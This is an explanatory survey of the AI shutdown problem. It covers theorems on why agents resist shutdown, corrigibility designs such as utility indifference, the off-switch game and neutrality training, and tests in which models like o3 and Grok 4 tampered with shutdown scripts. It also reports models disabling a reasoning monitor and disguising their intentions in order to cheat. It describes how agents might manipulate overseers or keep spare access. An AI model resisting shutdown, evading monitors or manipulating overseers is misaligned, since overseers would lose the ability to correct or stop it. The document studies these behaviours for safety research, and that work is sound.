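- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind how probability is divided between them.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a correspondingly lower chance of B.

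Thornley proves that an agent meeting six conditions will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers that. An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore either have no preference about whether it is pressed or fail to meet one of the conditions.

It is difficult for a useful agent to have no preference. Thornley adds a condition called completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from zero to five of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must then prefer four facts in a short run to two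 in a long one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, at most six can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. Since pressing the shutdown button turns a long run into a short one, the agent will often care whether somebody presses it.

Thornley's last theorem covers agents that, unlike those so far, must give something up to tamper, and it connects how much they would give up with their patience. Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up discovering 50 facts now to discover 101 facts at the next step, and that adding a step with no discoveries before a shutdown makes no difference to it. It then also prefers discovering nothing now and 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 facts now and shutting down. It would therefore give up those 50 facts, and all the resources it would have used to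 find them, to prevent the shutdown. A more patient agent would give up even more.

Developers could make agents impatient, but the agents would then lose much of their usefulness. An agent that cared only about its next step would have no reason to back up the insurer's database before moving it. Thornley finds a similar trade-off in how finely an agent distinguishes between outcomes. An agent that makes finer distinctions has more preferences, so it will more often have one about the shutdown button.

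The condition about tampering is the most natural one to break. Developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, even when interference would help it. Thornley doubts that they could be confident in the result. An agent trained not to block the button might still build a decoy, persuade people not to press the real one or ask another agent to block it. Even a general aversion to interference might be too weak if the agent came across an opportunity much better than anything in its training. These are good reasons not to treat the training as a guarantee, but they don't show that it would usually fail.

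Thornley concludes that anyone who wants to be sure an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button must be sure that the agent breaks at least one of the theorems' conditions. On a first look through the conditions, Thornley found none that developers could clearly break while keeping the agent both useful and easy to shut down. Thornley favors breaking completeness.

### What changes when somebody asks

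The agent in the opening example treats a shutdown as bad luck. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad argues that an agent would also learn something from a request to shut down, especially when the stakes are high.

Thorstad changes the problem in three ways. First, the agent has to shut down only in specified circumstances, since people may not want the same behaviour everywhere. Second, the agent responds to any kind of shutdown request, not only a button press. Third, the agent is allowed to cause a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe arguably ought to encourage people to stop it. The third change is sensible if the agent warns its operators, but less reassuring if it causes damage so that somebody will press the button, as Soares and colleagues feared.

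Thorstad is interested in cases where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. People who warn of this need to explain why nobody could simply switch the system off. They often answer that it is hard to build a competent agent that would accept shutdown. Thorstad asks whether the existing arguments establish this.

Thorstad illustrates the reply to Thornley with a dog that has picked something up on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but when Thorstad asks him to drop it, he does, because he prefers to drop it once asked. Thornley's theorem starts from an agent that hasn't received a request. A request could change the agent's beliefs, since people who want to stop it may have seen a danger that it missed. The request could also change what the agent values. An agent that cares about people's wishes wouldn't be indifferent to tampering after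 they had asked it to stop, so it would violate one of Thornley's conditions.

The opening example can include the change in beliefs. The chance of a shutdown is still 30%, and tampering still subtracts 0.05 from the agent's score, but people now ask for a shutdown only when they have noticed something wrong. In those cases, carrying on has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which the agent values at −10. In all other cases there is no danger. Disabling the button in advance now scores 0.95 − (0.3 × 0.1 × 10) = 0.65, which is less than the 0.70 for leaving it alone, so the agent leaves it alone. If a request does arrive, disabling the button scores 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, which is less than the 0 for shutting down, so the agent accepts the shutdown.

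If the agent values the disaster at only −5, disabling the button in advance scores 0.80, and the agent resists again. These figures are invented, but they show that whether a request changes the agent's choice depends on how much it believes the people asking and how much it cares about the harm they are worried about.

Thornley argues that it's hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad accepts this but sees a large gap between an agent that sometimes disobeys and one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He gives the example of a dog that doesn't always obey him but will not eat him.

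Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which extends the work of Turner and colleagues to trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the right behaviour in training. In a situation that training didn't cover, many of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. But on this assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no better prepared to leave an unattended albino snake alone. Thorstad points out that current models carry lessons from one case to similar ones, imperfectly but well enough to make the assumption implausible.

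Thorstad concludes that the existing arguments need substantial extra assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of an existential catastrophe, though this does not show that shutdown is easy. Thorstad adds that some designs meant to prevent resistance carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance, which may not be justified if the danger has been misjudged.

The conclusion also covers only part of the kill switch debate, because most emergencies that might call for a kill switch are far smaller than human extinction. In those cases, a request to stop may be a weaker warning. If the insurer's night manager cancelled the agent's password, the agent might mistake this for a routine change and look for another way in. A clear instruction to stop, with a reason, would give it more information.

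### Human override as a cost

Clark (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion in *The Veto Variable* by assuming that the agent learns nothing from people who intervene. Clark argues that people's power to override an agent lowers the expected value of almost any goal the agent could have. Let X be how much of its goal the agent would achieve if nobody ever intervened, v the chance that somebody does, and L the average loss if they do. The agent can expect to achieve X − vL. In the opening example, that is 1 − (0.3 × 1) = 0.70. A lower v helps the agent whatever its goal is, provided that it has to keep running for some time to achieve the goal and expects to lose from an intervention.

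An agent facing shutdown could comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who can stop it, or remove them. Clark argues that a well-chosen goal would prevent only some of this resistance. An agent whose goal is human welfare would defeat that goal by killing everyone, but it could still gain by ensuring that its overseers never used their power, for example by persuading them that nothing was wrong. Overseers sometimes intervene because of legal liability or political pressure, so even an agent that served people well might judge that some interventions would only hinder its goal.

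The small number of overseers makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 people can stop a system that serves 100 million. If everyone starts equally well off and only the overseers suffer, manipulating them could reduce total welfare by at most about one part in 100,000. For an agent that just adds up everyone's welfare, a slight improvement for everyone else would outweigh that loss. The calculation changes if living under a system that nobody can overrule is itself bad for people, because all 100 million then bear the loss.

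Clark acknowledges that the argument applies only to a "settled" agent, one that sees no value in human intervention for correcting either its goal or its mistakes. An agent that was certain of its goal but expected overseers to catch its errors might value the override. The agent's preferences must also be complete, so the argument would not apply to an agent built on Thornley's proposal. Clark describes the basic claim as nearly true by definition when these conditions hold, and says that how often real systems meet them is contested.

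The argument also shows that an agent has an incentive to resist shutdown, but not how strong that incentive is. Clark describes this as "an incentive, not a prediction". Influencing overseers takes effort, and an agent that people have little reason to stop may do best to comply. In the opening example, disabling the button wouldn't be worth the 0.05 it takes if the chance of a shutdown were below 5%.

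Clark and Thorstad disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they describe different kinds of agent. Clark's agent is settled on its goal and has already ruled out that an intervention could be a correction, while Thorstad's treats a request to shut down as evidence that something is wrong. Clark accepts that an agent uncertain about its own goal could, under certain conditions, prefer to defer to people. Neither paper establishes which kind of agent today's training produces.

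### Which agents do the arguments describe?

All of these arguments treat an agent as having fairly stable preferences that it acts on consistently. That description fits a chess program, but philosophers disagree about whether it fits advanced AI. Thorstad cites Adam Bales, who questions whether such systems would maximise anything. Clark reports that Turner has since warned that reward isn't what trained systems optimise. Reward shapes a system during training, but the trained system may pursue something else or no single thing.

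An agent with several goals may also decline to do something that would help with one of them. Thorstad notes that money would serve many personal goals, but that this is no reason to expect Thorstad to rob a bank, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that AI agents will try to take over the world, but it works less well for small acts of interference. Keeping a spare password looks nothing like robbing a bank, and an agent's other goals might not count strongly against it.

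The philosopher Dmitri Gallow questions the link between goals and survival more directly. Gallow considered agents with randomly chosen desires and found some bias towards keeping their desires and their options. But according to Clark, Gallow concluded that such an agent was no more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival. Clark replies that if an agent must keep running for a while to achieve its goal, a shutdown during that time sets the goal back, whatever the odds for randomly chosen desires. That reply is fair for the insurer's agent halfway through its work, but it doesn't cover an agent that could set up a nightly job and then stop, because Clark excludes goals that an agent could hand over to something else.

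Completeness is the most technical of the disputed assumptions. An agent can break it by having a "preferential gap" between two options, which is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two jobs would choose whichever one offered an extra pound a week, but someone who finds the jobs too different to compare may still be undecided after the raise. An agent with preferential gaps between long and short runs could prefer more facts to fewer without preferring either length of run. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) go further than Thornley, arguing in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that safe AI needs incomplete preferences.

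The arguments also assume that the agent knows about the shutdown mechanism and can affect it. Thornley gives MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example of a system that can't, so people can stop it whatever its goals. An agent with administrator rights over the machines it runs on may be able to interfere. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how the law might govern such agents, highlights Thornley's remaining question of whether tampering can always be made to lose the agent more than it would gain. In the opening example, the loss would have to rise from 0.05 to more than 0.30. A developer could raise it without first working out what the agent prefers, by putting the shutdown control on a separate system that the agent has no password for.

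## Can an agent be designed to accept shutdown?

Keeping the shutdown control out of an agent's reach works only until the agent finds a way to it, so researchers have also tried to design agents that would leave the control alone even if they could reach it. Several of these designs have mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees apply only to agents that follow a formula exactly, and each formula leaves something out.

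### Compensating the agent for being stopped

The agent in the opening example of the previous section disabled its shutdown button because finishing its task was worth 1 and being stopped was worth 0. A fixed reward for being stopped could easily be too small or too large. "Utility indifference", an idea associated with the researcher Stuart Armstrong, uses a correction that changes with the agent's prospects. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe it as a term that keeps the expected utility of staying on equal to the expected utility of shutting down:

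correction = expected value of carrying on − expected value of being stopped

In the example, the correction is 1 − 0 = 1, and the agent receives it whenever somebody presses the button. Leaving the button alone then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, while disabling it still scores 0.95, so the agent leaves it alone. Getting somebody to press the button would take effort and gain nothing. If the task were worth 2, the correction would rise to 2 and the agent would behave the same way.

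But an agent that does equally well whether or not it is stopped has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose a software update breaks the connection to the button. If the agent scores 0.99 for repairing the connection and 1 for ignoring it, it will leave the connection broken. If the program that listens for the shutdown signal uses memory that could raise the agent's score by 0.01, the agent will delete the program as clutter, much as the insurer's agent does with duplicate files.

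Thornley (2025) explains in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that such an agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody would ever shut it down. It would therefore start a project whose benefits would come in a year even if its operators would very likely switch it off on Friday. The agent can still know that shutdown is likely, because the correction changes only what it gains or loses. Other researchers have mentioned making an agent actually believe that shutdown is impossible. Thornley thinks this is worse, because the agent might discover the truth or might protect the false belief by adopting other false beliefs.

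### An agent that is unsure what people want

A different approach gives the agent a positive reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or press the off switch.

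Suppose the insurer's agent wants to delete a folder. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the folder holds duplicates, in which case deleting it is worth 10 to the insurer, and a 10% chance that it holds the only backups, in which case deleting it is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent asks a manager who always decides correctly, the manager allows the deletion only if the folder holds duplicates, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

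Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the agent thinks the action could help or harm. The gain is the smaller of the action's expected benefit and its expected harm. Here the expected benefit is 9 and the expected harm is 2, so the agent gains 2 by asking because the manager prevents that harm.

This works because the agent learns something from the manager's decision. If the manager pressed the switch 30% of the time regardless of what was in the folder, asking would be worth only 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, and the agent would do better to act without asking. The agent in the opening example was in roughly this position because it treated a shutdown as bad luck.

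Real managers fall somewhere in between. If the manager makes the wrong decision at rate e, asking is worth

9 × (1 − e) − 2 × e = 9 − 11e.

Asking is worth less than 7 once e is above 2/11, or about 18%. Needless refusals account for 9e of the 11e lost, so in this example an overcautious manager gives the agent a stronger reason to stop asking than a careless one does. The original paper assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which makes asking more worthwhile. For example, asking would still be worth about 7.9 if the manager wrongly blocked the good deletion 12% of the time and wrongly allowed the bad one 2% of the time.

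The agent tolerates fewer mistakes from the manager as it learns more. If it inspects the folder and becomes 99% sure that the files are duplicates, acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it stops asking once the manager errs more than about 2% of the time. An agent that was completely certain would defer only to a human who never erred. People would sometimes want an agent not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

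But an agent can be certain and wrong. An agent that was 99% sure it was deleting duplicates, but was right only 90% of the time, would ignore a manager who erred 5% of the time, leaving the insurer worse off. Clark accepts the case for deference only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and the human is reasonably rational. Making an agent very uncertain isn't a good solution either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that too much uncertainty makes the robot too inefficient to be useful.

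Deference can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the agent has compared every file with its duplicate, but the manager sees only a program's request to delete a large folder at three in the morning. Refusing is sensible, yet the insurer would have been better off if the agent had deleted the folder without asking. The manager might, however, infer from the request that the agent had checked the files. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reports that Garber and colleagues found that, surprisingly, giving the human more information, or the agent less, can make the agent less willing to wait.

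*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) raises the more basic objection that the agent in the game is already trying to do what is best for the human. Nobody knows how to guarantee that, and a kill switch is most needed when developers have got it wrong. An agent that was unsure how many duplicates a folder held, but didn't care about the insurer, would learn nothing useful from the manager's refusal.

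### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley wants an agent that would accept shutdown even if its goals were bad. To get around his earlier theorems, he proposes training agents to prefer one run over another only when both last the same time before shutdown. The fact-finding agent from the previous section, for example, would have no preference between any short run and any long one.

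Thornley defines preference by behaviour: an agent prefers one option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. He argues that an agent with no preference between short and long runs would not therefore choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent never faces a choice between a run that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long. If it allows shutdown, the operator may change her mind, and if it resists, it may fail, so each option gives some chance to every length.

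An agent with no preference about when it is shut down has no reason to give anything up to change the odds of an earlier or later shutdown. Thornley compares it to a customer in an ice-cream shop who likes five flavours equally and will get one by spinning a wheel. Paying the seller a dollar to bias the wheel would be a waste, because the customer doesn't mind which flavour comes up.

In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips learns that people want to shut it down. Resisting takes effort that would otherwise have made one paperclip, but it makes an early shutdown much less likely.

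| | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if stopped late | Chance of stopping late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because allowing it yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average, while resisting yields 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip if it is stopped early (1 rather than 0) and one more if it is stopped late (3 rather than 2), so it allows shutdown. Thornley calls this property neutrality and proves that a neutral agent never resists when resisting leaves it worse off at one length and no better off at any other. He expects this condition to hold in nearly every case, because effort that goes into resisting can't also go into the agent's goal.

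A neutral agent must also be able to plan ahead. Suppose it can either earn $1 now and nothing later, or invest now and earn $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if the agent is stopped early and the second is better if it is stopped late, so neutrality doesn't determine which it chooses. Thornley adds conditions under which the agent sums each option's value across the possible shutdown times, ignoring how likely each time is. Earning now is worth 1 whether the agent is stopped early or late, for a total of 2. Investing is worth 0 if it is stopped early and 3 if it is stopped late, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

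A neutral agent behaves as though it couldn't change its chance of being shut down, whereas a utility-indifferent agent behaves as though that chance were zero. Thornley compares the neutral agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die, but who would still save money and avoid serious injury. A neutral robot can likewise wait for a gap in the traffic, because Thornley defines "shutdown" as receiving a particular signal, not being hit by a car. But neutrality gives the agent no reason to spend resources repairing a broken shutdown button, since the repair would only change the chance of shutdown. Developers would have to train it to value the repair.

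### What a neutral agent might still do

Thornley discusses several cases in which neutral agents would behave badly. In one, an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. Having several shutdown mechanisms would address this problem. In another, an agent treats surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power, so it expects to make more paperclips if it resists and survives. Thornley expects this agent to put very little effort into resisting, because succeeding with little effort would be even better evidence of power.

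Recklessness is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. An early shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works honestly. If it isn't shut down early, it will earn another $100. On average, honest work earns $100 and theft earns $3. But theft earns $1 more than honest work whether the agent is stopped early or late, so a neutral agent steals. Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for not paying tax, they would rather have kept the money.

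Thornley replies that people can shut the thief down and retrain it to avoid illegal acts, repeating this until it behaves well. That is a good answer when the damage is small or reversible, as with a stolen $2, but a poor one for an agent with access to hospital systems, whose first mistake could cause serious, irreversible harm.

A neutral agent could also arrange in advance for something else to resist shutdown on its behalf. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets a chance at a profitable job. Before the toss, it may build a robot that will prevent an early shutdown only if the job is available. More of the long runs will then include the job, which in Thornley's example raises their average value from $2.50 to about $3.33 and leaves the short runs no worse. The agent has to commit itself beforehand, because after the toss it would no longer use resources to resist. Thornley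 thinks this commitment would usually take enough resources to deter the agent. It might not for an agent with administrator rights, which could schedule a script.

Hudson objects that neutral agents treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as though it were guaranteed. In the investment example, the agent ignored how likely each length was, so its totals would still be 2 and 3 if its chance of surviving were one in a million. Similarly, the insurer's agent might get a shutdown command halfway through moving the database, with just enough time left either to leave the records in order or to prepare for a job it will almost certainly never do. If the values were the same as in the investment example, it would prepare for the job.

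Thornley allows designers to give some run lengths more weight than others, so they could make long runs count for less. But they would have to set the weights in advance, and the weights wouldn't fall when the shutdown command arrived. The agent in this example would still shut down, which makes the objection less damaging, but an agent can accept shutdown and still shut down badly.

### Training for neutrality

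Neutrality has one large practical advantage, which is that researchers have a way to train it. An agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds. Its reward in each round is its ordinary score multiplied by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where λ is a number below 1, i is the number of the round, k is the number of run lengths available, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length. If λ is 0.9, there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds, then another long run earns 0.9 times the ordinary score and a short run earns 1.11 times. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, the best it can do is choose at random and then play well at whichever length it gets.

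An earlier experiment had tested this only on simple agents in a single maze. Cullen and colleagues trained larger agents on 976 mazes of up to five squares by five. The agents collected coins before a shutdown, which they could postpone by stepping on a button. In 200 new mazes, agents with ordinary training scored 0 for neutrality, meaning that they always chose the same run length in a given maze. The specially trained agents scored about 0.75, where 1 is an even split between run lengths. They also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, compared with 64% to 67% for the ordinary agents. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that random choice kept the agents from memorising the training mazes.

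They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the game. In 1,000 new scenarios, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run the other 564 times.

Another test came closer to the shutdown problem. The researchers gave the language model 100 scenarios in which it could gain more reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. It did so 91% of the time with ordinary training and 47% of the time with neutrality training. That is a large improvement, but 47% is close to what random choice would produce, and Thornley's theory is that a competent neutral agent wouldn't choose at random whether to resist. The small model may have treated the scenarios as another choice between a long run and a short one. Cullen and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether agents trained this way become neutral in Thornley's fuller sense.

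Thorstad argues that the method also greatly reduces performance, and that the researchers' measure of usefulness doesn't reflect this. Suppose a maze offers 2 coins in a short run and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and collects 100, while a perfectly neutral one chooses each length half the time and averages 51. Both get full marks for usefulness, because the measure compares an agent only with what was possible at the length it chose. Adding coins to the long run would increase the loss without limit.

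The criticism of the measure is correct, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. It is less clear how much the loss would matter outside a maze. The insurer, not its agent, normally decides how long the agent runs, and Thornley's agent still plans for the future. But nobody has yet shown that an agent trained this way can do a job as complicated as the insurer's.

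### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi scores the agent separately on five objectives instead of looking for a single goal that makes shutdown acceptable. In order of priority, the objectives are to wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with the weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience.

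Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. The agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so waiting adds 2 × 10 = 20 more to its total than acting does. By not waiting, it could gain at most 12 for honesty, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task, a total of 19. It can't gain anything on the off-switch objective, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. The agent therefore waits, however good the task looks. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it waits even if it is certain that it is right and the human makes mistakes.

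Nayebi proves that an agent following this scheme exactly will wait, preserve the switch and tell the truth in a single round. Real agents would have to learn the five scores from data, so he also proves a limit on how often an imperfect agent would fail:

chance of failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

C is the sum of the reciprocals of the safety margins, so it gets smaller as they widen. With the weights above, the margins are 1 for waiting (20 − 19), 5 for honesty (12 − 5 − 2) and, if the mildest irreversible step scores −0.5, 0.5 for caution (2.5 − 2). C is then 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2. If both errors were 0.01, the chance of failure would be at most 3.2 × 0.05 = 16%. This guarantee is loose even though the errors are very small compared with the 20 points at stake in waiting. Moving the weights further apart would tighten the guarantee, but would also magnify any error in the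 scores for the top objectives.

The guarantee becomes much weaker over several rounds. Nayebi's theorem for that case requires safety margins so large that the weights can supply them only if the agent values each round's reward at less than a tenth of the previous round's. The limit on failure also grows with the number of rounds, by a factor of more than 100 over three rounds and more than 10,000 over five for an agent that short-sighted. An agent that moves a database needs to plan over far more than five steps, so the theorem guarantees very little about it.

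An agent may also create other agents. Nayebi's scheme requires each new agent to inherit the same five objectives and pass them on to any agent it creates. This works if the developer controls how agents start others, but an attacker could alter a copy. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave. The proof takes an arbitrary computer program and builds an agent that does something forbidden if and only if the program finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which is known to be impossible.

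Nayebi proves that a checker could verify a limited number of an agent's steps efficiently and without revealing the developer's private data, and expects this to be practical for tests a few thousand tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). This would help an auditor see what an agent does during the next hour, but it wouldn't catch an altered agent that waited until the following week to act.

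The scheme also demands a lot of human attention. An agent that must never act without approval would ask the insurer's manager about every file. The manager, on whom the off switch depends, would soon start approving requests without reading them. Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and doing good are independent of each other, so an obedient agent can still do harm. His proof that the scheme benefits people on balance assumes an overseer who always stops harmful actions.

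### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson tries to keep the agent's original goal and remove only its reason to avoid being changed. He treats shutdown as a kind of "update" to the agent's goal, and his procedure gives the agent an easy way to refuse one. That makes tampering with the button pointless, because refusing costs nothing. The procedure then rewards each action as if the agent had refused any update, even if it accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting:

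new reward = value of the action if the agent refuses updates + bonus for accepting

In the opening example, going straight ahead while refusing any shutdown is worth 1, and disabling the button first is worth 0.95. With a bonus of 0.01, the four choices score as follows.

| | Refuse shutdown | Accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Disable the button first | 0.95 | 0.96 |

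The agent gets a bonus for being willing to accept shutdown, whether or not a shutdown comes. It therefore accepts shutdown and leaves the button alone, since it gains nothing by causing one. The agent also has to care only about the reward for its current action. Otherwise, it would want to avoid updates so it could collect later rewards. It still considers the long-term effects of its work on the task, because the value of each action includes them as predicted.

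Hudson proves that the procedure works for any goal that doesn't directly value the agent's own goals, and that it doesn't reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. The agent also lets people interrupt an action partway through. An extended version penalises the agent for creating other agents that would resist correction, though it assumes developers can list the actions that would create them.

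The design shares a weakness with utility indifference. The agent chooses its actions as though it could refuse any shutdown, so it has no reason to repair a broken shutdown channel and would remove a working one if that made the task easier. Hudson notes that developers must ensure that disrupting the channel always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. He also acknowledges that an agent might do serious damage before anyone asked it to stop, or block shutdown as a side effect of something else.

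The experiments are promising but limited. In a small maze, the trained agent usually accepted an authorised shutdown signal and disabled an unauthorised one, as intended. Agents trained by other methods almost never did both.

Hudson also tested three language models on programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When Hudson gave them the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, so the transformed goal made them much more willing to be caught but no more honest. Hudson changed only the instructions, so the experiment shows that the models could follow such a goal when asked,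 but it did not test whether training would make them keep to it.

### What developers tell their models

The leading developers rely mainly on written principles and training. Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave, gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not try to get its way by lying, sabotaging work or resisting shutdown or retraining. Anthropic wants this commitment to hold even when Claude is confident in its own judgement, so the constitution is closer to Nayebi's ranking than to the off-switch game, where deference fades as confidence grows.

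OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. A 2025 version barred the model from pursuing self-preservation or shutdown evasion as goals of its own. The October 2026 revision makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

Both documents describe what people want more clearly than any of the formulas do, and they cover situations that a maze doesn't. But a model trained on examples and judgements that reflect a rule may learn a slightly different rule, such as accepting shutdown only when the request looks like the ones in training. Nayebi makes a related criticism of the usual training methods, which combine helpfulness, honesty and obedience into one learned score. Such a score doesn't ensure that the model will obey the off switch when doing so conflicts with finishing the task.

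Training of this kind could still make the formal designs work better. Thornley points out that even a "weak and patchy" aversion to resisting shutdown would give an agent another reason not to resist. His proof requires only that the agent have some reason not to resist, so an aversion too weak to stop an ordinary agent could be enough to stop a neutral one.

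## Do today's AI models resist shutdown in tests?

Some models resist shutdown in some tests. The rates range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the instructions. The tests measure two behaviours that are easy to confuse. An agent disobeys if it carries on working after somebody tells it to stop. It tries to prevent a shutdown if it interferes with the mechanism that would stop it, or with the people who would use that mechanism. If the insurer's night manager types "stop" and the agent deletes another folder, the agent has disobeyed, but the manager can still end the program that carries out the agent's instructions. If the agent has already altered that program so that the manager can't end it, the manager needs help from somebody else.

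### A shutdown in the middle of a maths quiz

The best-known experiment gave models a chance to prevent a shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research published it in 2026 as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. A model solved a series of maths problems on a test computer, typing a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it saw a notice that fetching the next problem would run a script to shut the computer down. The model could fetch the problem anyway and leave the job unfinished, or tamper with the script and carry on.

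*The Law of Stop* says the study included more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. According to Thorstad, the researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad finds this unsurprising because the models had a job to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

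The models resisted much less often when the user's message included a sentence telling them to allow the shutdown. GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the user added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and 2% when the user told it to put allowing the shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction".

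Where the instruction appeared also mattered. Developers often put standing rules in a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's messages and is supposed to prioritize over them. *The Law of Stop* reports that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. It gives resistance rates of up to 97% for models explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, and concludes that an instruction, however firm, is "only another consideration the model weighs". That seems too pessimistic about the effect of wording, given how far Grok 4's rate fell. The effect of placement is more worrying, because a company that wanted its agents to accept shutdown would probably put the rule in the system prompt.

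Thorstad objects that this was a single study of a single task, in which continuing did no significant harm, and that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. The last point slightly understates how often other models resisted. Palisade also found that OpenAI's o4-mini resisted about 23% of the time when the instruction was in the system prompt. A one-week project published by BlueDot later repeated that condition and found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs.

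### Did the models understand what to do?

The Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models suspected that the instructions were simply unclear. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), the team rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored it more strictly. Anything except immediately fetching the next problem counted as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around first.

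By this standard, Gemini complied in 7% of runs under the original instructions and in 84% when the user's message warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. In the other 16%, its written reasoning was that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. When the team then stated that the shutdown took precedence over everything else and explained that the way to allow it was to keep fetching problems, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs.

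It also complied in all 1,000 runs when the message added that a newer model would replace it and that its files would be wiped. Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500 runs each. When the shutdown request came only after the models had submitted their answers, all three complied every time, even with the original unclear instructions.

BlueDot's project confirmed the result for o4-mini, which didn't resist once in 100 runs with the clearer instructions. A model that resisted 3% of the time would still show no resistance in about one in 20 such tests, so a small test can't rule out occasional resistance. For 1,000 runs, the corresponding rate is 0.3%, and a company that stopped its agents thousands of times a day would still see resistance at that rate.

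Google DeepMind's researchers describe the danger as accidents rather than models pursuing their own agenda. They tried the Palisade study's clarified instructions in their own version of the test and found them less effective, although the meaning was much the same. That supports their view that small changes in wording matter a great deal. This is a concern for operators, who have to stop an agent with whatever words come to mind.

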